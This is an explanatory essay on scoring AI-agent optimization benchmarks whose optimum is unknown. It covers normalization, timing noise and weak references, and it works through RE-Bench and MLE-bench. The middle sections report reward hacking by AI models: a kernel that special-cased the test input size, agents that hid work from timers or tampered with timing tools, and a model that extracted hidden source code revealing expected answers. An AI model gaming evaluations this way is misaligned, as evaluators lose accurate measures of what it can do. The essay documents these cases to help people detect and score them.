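# Scoring open-ended optimization tasks whose best achievable result is unknown

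## What makes these tasks hard to score

In an open-ended optimization task, the goal is to reach the best possible value of some measurable quantity, but nobody knows what that value is. The quantity may be the running time of a program, the error of a trained model, the density of a packing or the minutes a battery needs to charge without damage. Engineers and mathematicians have long worked on such problems. Researchers now also give them to AI agents (language models that write and run code, then revise it based on the results) and collect them into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. Choosing that rule is difficult because when an agent submits a program that runs in 10 seconds, nobody knows how close that is to the best possible time.

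A task such as reducing a delay has no fixed maximum score, unlike an ordinary exam, where every question has an answer key. A mark of 80% on an exam shows both how much the candidate got right and how much was left to get. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that improve themselves, points out that gains on an exam out of a hundred have to shrink as the total rises, because nobody can gain more than the marks still missing.

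*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) distinguishes between scoring against an answer and scoring by a preference. Somebody has to write an answer for each task, and it stops being informative once agents reach it. A preference such as "faster is better" can be written once for a whole class of tasks, and it still applies after agents have passed every human. Benchmarks often measure a quantity that they could score by preference, then discard the measurement. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's query but reports only whether the time met a threshold. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a threshold.

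The 10 seconds cannbe converted into a percentage of the best achievable result, because that result is unknown. If the fastest possible program takes 9 seconds, the agent has nearly finished, but if it takes a tenth of a second, most of the possible improvement remains. Zero seconds cannot serve as the top mark, since no program can reach it. For a quantity that should grow, such as the number of points in a geometric arrangement, zero is not even at the good end of the scale.

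*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts problems into three kinds. A solved problem has a known optimum, an improvable problem has working solutions but no known optimum, and an exploratory problem has no working solution. The scoring difficulty lies with improvable problems, because a solved problem's optimum can serve as the top score and an exploratory problem has nothing to measure yet.

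### Why nobody knows the optimum

Some tasks have too many candidates to try them all. In a Golomb ruler, no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart, and the task is to make the ruler as short as possible for a given number of marks. With four marks, the shortest has length 6 (marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6) and can be found by hand. Two marks sit at the ends, so a ruler with n marks and length L leaves $\binom{L-1}{n-2}$ ways to place the rest (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026, *SqueezeBench*). For 28 marks and a length of 585, that is about 10<sup>45</sup>. A clever search can skip most of these candidates, but their number grows with every added mark, and the search soon becomes intractable.

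Proving that no better solution exists is a separate task from finding a good one, and often harder. A ruler with four marks must be at least 6 long, because the marks form six pairs, the six distances must all differ, and six different positive whole numbers cannot all be 5 or less. For 28 marks, the same argument rules out only lengths below 378. Stronger machine-checked proofs in SqueezeBench rule out lengths below 536, and its shortest certified ruler measures 585. Practical coding tasks rarely have even bounds like these. *FrontierSmith* (2026), which presents a system for generating open-ended coding problems, describes them as lacking "tractable certificates of optimality", meaning proofs of optimality that are short enough to check.

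A limit may also depend on methods that nobody has invented yet. Until October 2026, the fastest known way to multiply two n-bit numbers took on the order of n log n steps, which mathematicians widely thought was optimal (Harvey, 2026, *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*). Then OpenAI released an algorithm, found by an AI model, that needs slightly fewer. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes N log N operations for N samples. That had been the benchmark since 1965 (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*), but in November 2026 OpenAI proved that the true minimum in the standard theoretical model is about N times the square root of log N.

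Experts can also overestimate what is achievable. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n<sup>ω</sup> steps, and the exponent ω cannot be less than 2 because the answer alone has n<sup>2</sup> entries. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) remembers colleagues who were extremely confident that ω equals 2. OpenAI has now proved that it is exactly 9/4. Using 2 as the top mark for matrices would therefore have set a target that no algorithm can reach, whereas using n log n as the top mark for multiplying numbers would have set the target too low.

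These theorems concern how the amount of computation grows for very large inputs, and they are little help in finding the shortest possible running time on a particular machine, which is usually even less well understood. For most GPU kernels (small programs for a graphics processor), nobody knows the minimum running time, and more effort often makes them faster, so a score based on speed has no known maximum. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, goes as far as to assert that engineers can always make a kernel faster, which cannot be literally true because a chip moves data at a finite speed.

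### The parts of a score

Suppose a program runs in 100 seconds, and a human expert rewrites it to run in 20. Three agents then work on the original program.

| Result | Running time |
|---|---|
| Original program (baseline) | 100 seconds |
| Expert's version (reference) | 20 seconds |
| Agent A | 25 seconds |
| Agent B | 10 seconds |
| Agent C | 2 seconds |

The seconds are the raw score, which is the quantity the task measures, in its own units. The baseline is the starting or weak solution, and the reference is the strong one, often an expert's. Many scoring rules give the baseline a 0 and the reference a 1. These two are called the anchors because they fix the scale. A normalized score is a raw score expressed relative to the anchors.

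A submission must pass the gate, a pass-or-fail check that it is valid, before its score counts. For the faster program, the gate would test whether it still produces the right output. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) includes a task of packing irregular block shapes into the smallest possible grid. The evaluator first checks that no shapes overlap or stick out, then computes the share of the grid that the shapes cover. A human expert's packing reached 87% and GPT-5's reached 47%. These are raw scores and can't be read as exam marks, because a density of 100% would mean no gaps, which the shapes may not allow.

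Even combining the validity gate with the raw score takes care. InnoGym multiplies them, so an invalid solution gets 0. This works as long as higher scores are better and every valid score is positive. In some Frontier-Eng tasks, the goal is to make a structure lighter and the score is its weight as a negative number, so an invalid design scored 0 would beat every valid one. Frontier-Eng's evaluators therefore return the validity flag and the raw score separately, and the raw score is meaningful only when the flag is 1.

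Benchmark designers choose the anchors, and their choices vary widely. A Frontier-Eng task on running a data center starts from a controller that does almost nothing. For its machine-learning tasks, *OPT-BENCH* (2026) uses starting solutions that an agent drafts and four PhD-level experts refine, so that they work but leave room for improvement. At the upper end, *FrontierCS 2* (2026) takes a published paper, deletes the code for the paper's contribution and uses that code as the reference. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 5.5, passes in 58% of its runs.

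An agent's score can depend heavily on the kind of reference used. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) tests agents on 69 mathematical construction problems. For 30 of them the reference is a published record, and for the other 39 it is a result Zhang generated with standard construction and search methods. Claude Opus 5.5, with code and web access, averaged 0.985 times the reference on the first group and 2.43 times the reference on the second. It did not beat any of the published records, but a reader who saw only the 2.43 might conclude that it had far surpassed human mathematics.

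The last part is the budget, meaning the time, money or number of attempts the agent may use. In Frontier-Eng's main comparison, each model gets 100 rounds of proposing and testing. A raw score is incomplete without its budget, because working conditions can change it a lot. On Zhang's scale, where 100 means matching the references on average, Opus 5.5 scored 69.81 with a single response per problem and no tools, and 180.06 with code, web access and up to two hours.

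The optimum, the best value that any valid solution could reach, is not one of these parts. People tend to confuse it with the best known result or with a bound. The best known result is the best valid raw score anyone has achieved. A bound is a proved limit that no solution can pass, though it may be that no solution reaches it either. Zhang's cap sets illustrate the difference. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points in a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In six dimensions, the best known cap set has 112 points and a proof shows that none can have more, so 112 is the best known result, the bound and the optimum. In twelve dimensions, the best published set has 12,928 points and the proved bound is 50,571. The optimum lies somewhere in that range, so the published set may be the largest possible or only about a quarter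 of that size.

In the table, 2 seconds becomes the best known result once C's program passes the gate, but the optimum remains unknown. The reference stays at 20 seconds unless somebody replaces it. A bound would be a time that provably no program can beat, perhaps because reading the input already takes that long.

C's program takes 8 seconds less than B's, a smaller improvement than the 15 seconds between A and B. But it is also five times as fast as B's, while B's is only two and a half times as fast as A's. Which improvement is larger therefore depends on whether we compare differences or ratios, and neither measures how much more able C is. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform for comparing numerical optimization algorithms, argues against inferring ability from such figures. How much harder it is to reach a value half as large can't be known in advance,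 because it depends on the problem and even on the particular values. Going from 10 seconds to 2 might take a standard trick that B overlooked, or it might take a new algorithm.

### What a good score should do

Hansen and colleagues want a performance measure that does more than rank results. Ideally, it should also show that one result is "x times better" than another, spread typical results over a wide range rather than between 0.98 and 1, relate to the real world and be simple. Five requirements matter most when the optimum is unknown and agents may beat every available reference.

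1. It should keep the order of results. On the same task, a better valid solution should never score lower than a worse one.
2. It should keep separating agents above the reference. When Dong and colleagues re-ran a Terminal-Bench task on speeding up a portfolio calculation, every run of three models passed. The median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two, and the pass mark hid the difference.
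3. It should stay comparable over time. Across 57 reports that seven laboratories published with their leading models, Dong and colleagues could compare only a third of the agent results with those for the same laboratory's previous model.
4. It should resist gaming. *Audit the Scaffold* warns that measures without a ceiling are especially open to it, since a system can drive the number up while the real quality of its work falls.
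5. It should mean something outside the benchmark. Anyone who waits for a program understands 2 seconds, whereas a score of 1.7 needs an explanation.

No method in use meets all of these requirements equally well, and some of them conflict. Capping scores at the reference limits what an agent can gain by faking a very high result, but it also gives B and C the same score. Adopting a new, stronger reference lets their scores differ again, but it changes what earlier scores mean. Scores in seconds are easy to understand, but averaging them with kilograms or packing densities makes no sense.

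The main families of methods make different trade-offs. Human normalization measures where a result falls between the baseline and an expert's solution. The log-ratio score expresses gains as multiples and can keep rising past the reference. Headroom estimates measure how much improvement remains, using a bound where one exists. A moving reference rises whenever someone beats it. Rankings compare agents only with one another, without a common scale. Effort-based measures convert a result into the time or money that a skilled human, or the agent itself, needs to reach it.

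## Checking the measurement and the reference solution

Agent C cut the running time from 100 seconds to 2, while the expert had cut it to 20. C may have found a better algorithm, but the timer may also have missed part of the work, or the program may skip the calculation and return an answer that happens to pass the test. Because the best achievable time is unknown, we can't tell from the running time alone which of these happened.

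Something similar happened on KernelBench, a set of 250 GPU-kernel tasks that compares each kernel with PyTorch, the standard software for running neural networks. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that appeared to run 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The task was to replace every negative number in a table with zero and leave the rest unchanged. All the test numbers lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the kernel checked whether the input had the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. Capping the score at the reference would have reduced the error in the score, but a kernel that did no work would still have received full marks. No later step, such as normalizing or averaging, can correct a raw score like this.

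### Testing the gate

Zhang and colleagues made the correctness gate stricter by running each kernel on four versions of the input: the original values and those values multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. The agent does not see these tests, and a kernel that fails any of them gets no speed score. The input's size stays the same throughout, because programmers legitimately write fast kernels for one known size. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) instead counts untested sizes and memory layouts among KernelBench's flaws. By its estimate, KernelBench overstated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. Which view is right depends on the use the task specifies, since a kernel for one fixed model needs to handle only that model's sizes, while a kernel for a general library needs to handle all sizes.

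The gate also has to tolerate small differences in the output, because computers round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the tolerance is too tight, the gate rejects good kernels. If it is too loose, an agent can save time by calculating less precisely than the task requires. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) set most tolerances in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel tasks, by running a trusted program many times on random inputs and adding a 25% margin.

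Gates reject some valid kernels and accept some invalid ones. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing gates on 716 kernels. Its audit checks whether the output is right, whether the kernel did the work itself instead of calling a forbidden library, and whether the timer covered all of the work. Of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, each gate wrongly rejected between 9 and 21. Among the kernels that a gate accepted and the audit could decide, more than half failed the audit. That failure rate should not be applied to ordinary submissions, because the collection includes kernels built as test cases.

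Designers can test a gate before any agent tries it. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) plants faults that make kernels compute wrong results, then counts how many of those faults the gate catches.

### Repeated runs and lucky winners

A valid program's running time varies from run to run, depending on the processor's other work, the contents of its cache and competition for bandwidth. To limit this variation, Lin and colleagues fix the chip's clock speed, empty its cache before each timed run and let only one program use the chip at a time. They run each kernel 10 times without timing it, then time 50 runs, and repeat the procedure three times.

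Timing the reference against itself shows how much noise remains, because any difference between two copies of the same program is noise. Li and colleagues run the two copies in alternating order and estimate a 95% interval for the ratio of their times. If a kernel's reference fails this test, for example because the interval excludes 1 or is wider than 0.1, they withhold the kernel's speedup. A claimed speedup of 5% on such a task could be noise.

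Repeating runs makes each measured time more precise, but choosing the best of many results introduces a bias. Suppose an agent writes 16 versions of a program that all really take 20 seconds, and the timing error has a standard deviation of 1 second. On average, the fastest version will appear to take 18.2 seconds, a speedup of about 10% that isn't real. With four versions, the fastest would appear to take 19.0 seconds. Averaging 25 timings of each of the 16 versions reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 seconds, and the fastest then appears to take about 19.6 seconds.

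Usually some versions really are better, so the winner is partly good and partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this mixture. If the true times vary with standard deviation s and the timing error has standard deviation e, both following a bell curve, the best of K versions appears to beat the average version by

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2},$$

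where κ is 1.03 for four versions and 1.77 for sixteen. Only a share s²/(s²+e²) of that lead is real. If s and e are both 1 second, the best of 16 seems to lead by 2.5 seconds, and half of that is luck.

Records are especially vulnerable to measurement error. If a new program is really 1 second slower than the record, and a single timing has a standard error of 1 second, the program will still appear to set a record about one time in six. The false record then blocks real progress, because later programs have to beat a time that no program achieved.

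Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions the process had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

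The remedy is to choose the solution using one set of measurements and report its score on another. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 machine-learning tasks, an agent can submit any number of solutions over 24 hours and sees a validation score after each one. Whenever a submission takes the lead on validation, the system also scores it on hidden test data without showing the agent the result. On a task about faster text generation, Claude Fable 5.1's best validation score could only go up, but the hidden score of its leading solution fell at least once. The hidden scores must never be used to choose the winner, because each agent's best hidden score would be subject to the same luck.

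When the task is to speed up a program, timing the selected program again removes the bias from choosing the best result. Repeating the timings on the same machine won't show whether the gain depends on that machine.

### Replaying the reference on other machines

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the reference solutions of GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, three benchmarks in which agents speed up real open-source software. Each task comes with an official reference patch, a code change that is supposed to make the software faster. Chen and colleagues ran all 740 patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors released between 2019 and 2025. They did three rounds on each machine type, for a total of 12 replays per patch.

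| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Reference faster than the baseline in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Reference valid by the benchmark's own rule in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median variation between replays (percentage points) | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

Almost all the patches still ran. The failures came from the size of the gains and the rules for what counts as a gain. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times on each selected test, so a patch can beat the baseline on every machine and still miss that threshold on one of them. Requiring success in all 12 replays is also strict, and Chen and colleagues accept that it may exclude some usable tasks.

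SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, which is that its reference patches typically save too little time to measure reliably. The median patch cuts running time by 0.03%, while running time varies by about 1.4% from one replay to another, even though SWE-Perf is the least noisy of the three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the tasks were built. SWE-Perf times the unit tests that the software projects already had, and these may barely use the code that the patch made faster.

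Such a reference makes a normalized score meaningless, because the score divides the time an agent saved by the time the reference saved. An agent that changed nothing, but whose run happened to be 1.41 seconds faster, would appear to have achieved 47 times the expert's improvement.

The replay also shows why a benchmark should run the reference beside each submission. If the reference's 20 seconds came from an older machine, a submission that takes 10 seconds on a new one may be faster only because of the hardware. Both runs must also use the same settings. By default, PyTorch leaves off a mode that multiplies matrices much faster on recent NVIDIA chips, with little loss of accuracy. Users can turn it on with one line of code. Zhang and colleagues found that turning it on made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of KernelBench's tasks.

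With the faster PyTorch and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup dropped from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On tasks that chain several operations, the faster PyTorch setting alone reduced the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests reduced it to 0.85. Most of the apparent lead on those tasks came from comparing the kernels with a slower PyTorch setting, and little of it came from cheating. The models, tested in May 2026, wrote their kernels without running and revising them, so agents that can do both may well beat the faster PyTorch.

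### Inspecting results that look too good

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task. Lin and colleagues group the methods they saw in kernel benchmarks into hiding work from the timer, reusing answers from an earlier run, and tampering with the measuring tools. They flagged 14.5% of the submissions agents made while the team was building SOL-ExecBench.

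Kernel benchmarks have responded by controlling more of the measurement. SOL-ExecBench supplies fresh copies of the inputs for every run, waits for all work to finish before it stops the clock, and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. *CANN Bench* (2026) writes such protections into its specification, which gives a kernel credit for speed only if the evaluator can validate its output and trace the measured time to the kernel itself. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the kernel inside the full AI system that would use it and measures that system's speed and accuracy. Work hidden from a small test then either adds to the total time or spoils the output.

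Some exploits still get through, so a result far above the reference needs a closer look. SOL-ExecBench calculates a minimum time for each task from the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. When a kernel seems to beat that minimum, the team reviews both the kernel and the calculation. The kernel may be legitimate, because the calculation uses only the size of the data and doesn't account for savings from features such as repeated values.

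GSO inspects the code even when the result isn't extraordinary. Shetty and Jain (2025), two of its developers, give GPT-5 the agent's patch, the expert's patch, the tests and a description of what counts as gaming, and take the majority vote of several answers. They found that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. Many of these would have failed anyway, because GSO also requires 95% of the expert's speedup. The GSO leaderboard now shows a "Hack-Adjusted" score next to the original.

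Comparing a patch with the expert's can raise suspicion, but a different method isn't evidence of cheating. Chen and colleagues looked at 66 tasks on which no public submission had matched the reference. In 11, the best patch used a different kind of optimization and still reached at least 90% of the reference's speedup. A person therefore has to review surprising cases, and SOL-ExecBench requires human review before any solution becomes part of its scale.

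Strict checking can leave many tasks without an accepted kernel. Li and colleagues tried to pick one kernel for each of 232 tasks using their audit. They found an acceptable kernel for only 62 tasks (27%), and reviewers judged one of those kernels unsafe. The existing gates selected kernels for between 40% and 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of those kernels were unsafe.

### Scoring a run that cheated

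Once reviewers have found a cheat, someone has to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, showed how much can depend on this decision when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

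| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the runs as failures measures what Sol achieved within the rules, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the runs as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

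The choice determined whether Sol looked ordinary or far ahead of other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

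More careful detection would not have settled the matter. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. METR warns on the same page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the result may reflect the prompt. The problem may be shrinking. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks.

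Evaluators face the same choice on an open-ended task. They can give a cheating run the baseline's score, drop the run, or repeat it with clearer instructions. Publishing the result under each treatment, as METR did, lets readers see how much the choice matters.

### Signs that a reference is too weak

An honest, precise measurement can still mislead if the reference is easy to beat. When the reference left PyTorch's fast mode unused, changing a setting was enough to beat it. A reference is also easy to beat if the starting program does unnecessary work. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) used a language model to find and exclude KernelBench tasks whose original program was inherently inefficient or did calculations that could not affect the output. Speeding up a program by deleting useless work is weak evidence of an agent's skill at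 optimization.

A high pass rate is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues examined ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had survived all their replays. On 384 of the tasks, at least one submission matched or beat the reference. The references may be weak or the agents strong, and taking the best of ten makes success more likely in either case. Whatever the reason, such references do little to distinguish the best agents from one another.

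A physical limit can help tell these explanations apart. Across SOL-ExecBench's tasks, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over the PyTorch program and how close its running time came to the calculated minimum for the chip. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum. They therefore use the PyTorch program only to define the correct output, and measure speed against a stronger solution.

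They built that stronger solution by having several agents optimize each program over several rounds, then keeping the fastest version. Each new group of agents could start from the previous group's valid solutions. This makes the reference much harder to beat by accident, but the fastest of many timed programs is also likely to have had a lucky timing, so it needs to be timed again before anyone uses it to score others.

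## Normalizing against human experts

The most common formula for a normalized score is linear. It divides the agent's improvement over the baseline by the reference's improvement:

$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{x-b}{r-b}$$

Here x is the agent's raw score, b is the baseline and r is the reference. A result halfway between the baseline and the reference gets 0.5, and one worse than the baseline gets a negative score. The same formula works when lower values are better, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign.

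In the running example, the expert saved 80 of the original program's 100 seconds. Agent A saved 75 seconds and scores 0.94, B saved 90 and scores 1.13, and C saved 98 and scores 1.23. Converting the times to speeds would change these scores, but converting seconds to minutes would not, because it divides both the agent's and the expert's savings by 60.

| Result | Seconds per run | Score from time | Runs per hour | Score from speed |
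|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Expert's version | 20 | 1 | 180 | 1 |
| Agent A | 25 | 0.94 | 144 | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 10 | 1.13 | 360 | 2.25 |
| Agent C | 2 | 1.23 | 1,800 | 12.25 |

The programs and their order are the same in both cases, but C appears slightly better than the expert when we measure time and twelve times better when we measure speed. No program could score more than 1.25 on the time scale, because that would require a negative running time.

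The baseline also affects the score. If the original program had taken 1,000 seconds, A would score 0.995 and B 1.01, both almost the same as the expert. When the starting program is very poor, anyone who fixes its worst fault scores close to the expert. A baseline close to the reference instead exaggerates small differences, as with SWE-Perf's patches, where a random change in running time received a score many times the expert's.

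### Choosing the humans

A benchmark can define the "human expert" result in several ways. Suppose five experts each spend a day on the program, and their versions run in 50, 35, 30, 24 and 18 seconds. The benchmark could use the median result of 30 seconds, the best result of 18, or a 20-second version that its designers prepared separately. Agent A, at 25 seconds, scores 1.07 against the median, 0.91 against the best and 0.94 against the designers' version. A would beat the human expert only if the benchmark used the median.

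The best result also depends on how many people try. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of five will be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the average, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Hiring more people therefore raises the reference even if the added people are no better. The median doesn't tend to rise with the number of people, though a median of three or five people is imprecise.

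How a benchmark treats experts' failed attempts affects its human reference. METR's time-horizon estimates measure a task's length by the average time of the people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then look harder for people. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The estimated pace of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation. Similarly, an optimization benchmark makes its human reference look stronger if it drops experts whose programs were invalid or no faster than the original.

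ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, though the published data are not enough to tell whether it did. On an optimization benchmark, this bias would make a score of 0.8 on a hard task a greater achievement than 0.8 on an easy one.

Working conditions matter as much as the choice of experts. An expert with a week will usually produce a faster program than the same expert with a day. An expert on a flat fee may stop once the program is respectable, while a bonus tied to the final running time gives a reason to keep going. Contests add prizes and reputation as incentives, but their entrants are self-selected.

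Tools have become especially hard to specify because experts now work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight. Describing a reference as "an expert with eight hours" is therefore incomplete without naming the AI model, if any, that the expert could use. Banning AI would keep the reference human, but it would test people without a tool that many of them now use in their work.

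### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with people on research engineering, the practical work of building and improving AI models. Its seven tasks, called environments, fall into three groups, according to an interview with METR's Neev Parikh in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*: making programs run faster, reducing a model's loss (its prediction error) and raising a model's win rate.

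RE-Bench uses the linear formula, with the starting solution at 0 and a strong solution that METR prepared separately at 1. Scores can go above 1. In one environment, participants get a fine-tuning script and must do the same training in less time. Suppose, in round numbers, that the script starts at 300 seconds, METR's solution takes 100, and a participant reaches 150. The formula would give (300 − 150)/(300 − 100), or 0.75, if applied to the seconds directly. RE-Bench takes the logarithm of the running time first, so that halving the time always adds the same amount to the score, and the participant gets 0.63.

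METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. The experts made some improvement (a score above 0) in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference (a score of at least 1) in 24%. An agent that scored 0.9 would therefore fall short of the reference but could still have beaten most of the experts.

METR then compared the experts with agents built on the leading models of 2024, giving both the same total time. They could divide that time among several attempts and keep the best result.

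| Total time | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts narrowly beat the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Agents could write and test a solution much faster than people, which gave them an early lead, but they gained less from extra time. The ratios between scores need care because they depend on where the scale puts 0. After two hours, a person may only just have understood the code and improved it slightly. A score of 0.2 is four times 0.05 but only 0.15 higher, while a score of 1.2 is twice 0.6 and 0.6 higher. The 32-hour result also compares the agent with the best of several human attempts, which is a higher standard than a single expert working for a day.

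Agents have since closed the gap. METR classifies each RE-Bench run as a success or a failure in its published logs, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives the average for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. A later model can score at most three points higher, however much faster its programs are. The original scores have no such limit, so they would still separate the models.

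Opus 4.6 scored so high on RE-Bench that the results raised METR's estimate of its overall time horizon. About 15% of the tasks behind METR's time horizon estimates are public, including RE-Bench. Excluding the public tasks makes little difference for most models but reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The model may be unusually good at optimization, or it may have seen material about these tasks in training. Comparing its scores with the human reference shows only the size of the gain, not which explanation is correct.

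Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, so by November 2026 the result no longer depended on one model or one old benchmark. In 2024, the experts still led when both they and the models had a full working day.

The same update included tasks that depend more on judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task offers feedback comparable to a program's running time, which immediately shows an agent the effect of every change.

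### Medals from human contests

A human reference can also come from public contests instead of hired experts. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, keeps public leaderboards of all entrants. *MLE-bench*, which OpenAI released in 2024, turns 75 of these contests into tasks for agents and compares each agent's result with the human leaderboard. It awards medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams.

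| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

In a contest with 2,000 teams, gold goes to the top 14, silver extends to 100th place and bronze to 200th. With 150 teams, bronze extends to 60th place, so a bronze medal can mean beating 90% of the field or only 60%. The field also includes professionals, students and people who submitted once and left, so the top 10% of entrants is not the same group as the top 10% of experts.

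The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal, so the bronze threshold is the pass mark. An agent that comes 199th out of 2,000 gets the same credit as one that comes first, and one that just misses bronze gets no more than one that barely improves on a starting solution. The leaderboard contains enough information to distinguish these results, but the medal rate doesn't use it.

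When MLE-bench came out, its best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of the contests. With eight attempts per contest, the rate doubled to 34.1%, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*. More running time raised GPT-4o's rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. To make entries comparable, OpenAI asks entrants in its *MLE-bench* code repository to repeat the whole evaluation at least three times and report the average with its standard error, rather than only the luckiest run.

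By March 2026, the leading entry was Disarray, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* page lists its medal rate as 77.78% overall and 90.91% on the 22 simplest contests, or 20 medals out of 22. A better agent can win at most two more medals on the simple set. Agents could still rise far on many of the leaderboards, from bronze to first place, without changing the medal rate.

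Borrowed leaderboards are cheap and can include thousands of people, far more than any evaluator could hire. However, the people and the agents worked under different conditions. MLE-bench recommends 24 hours, 36 processor cores and one graphics processor per contest, while human teams could spend weeks and use whatever hardware they had. The human results date from when each contest ended, but winning teams often publish their methods afterwards, and an agent may have learned from those write-ups. MLE-bench examined this problem, known as contamination, in its original experiments.

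### References mistaken for ceilings

*OPT-BENCH* also uses Kaggle's gold medals. It has 20 machine-learning tasks and 10 classic combinatorial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. For the machine-learning tasks, the linear formula gives the starting solution a score of 0 and a gold-medal solution a score of 1. OPT-BENCH calls the gold-medal solution the "upper bound" and "functional ceiling" of performance.

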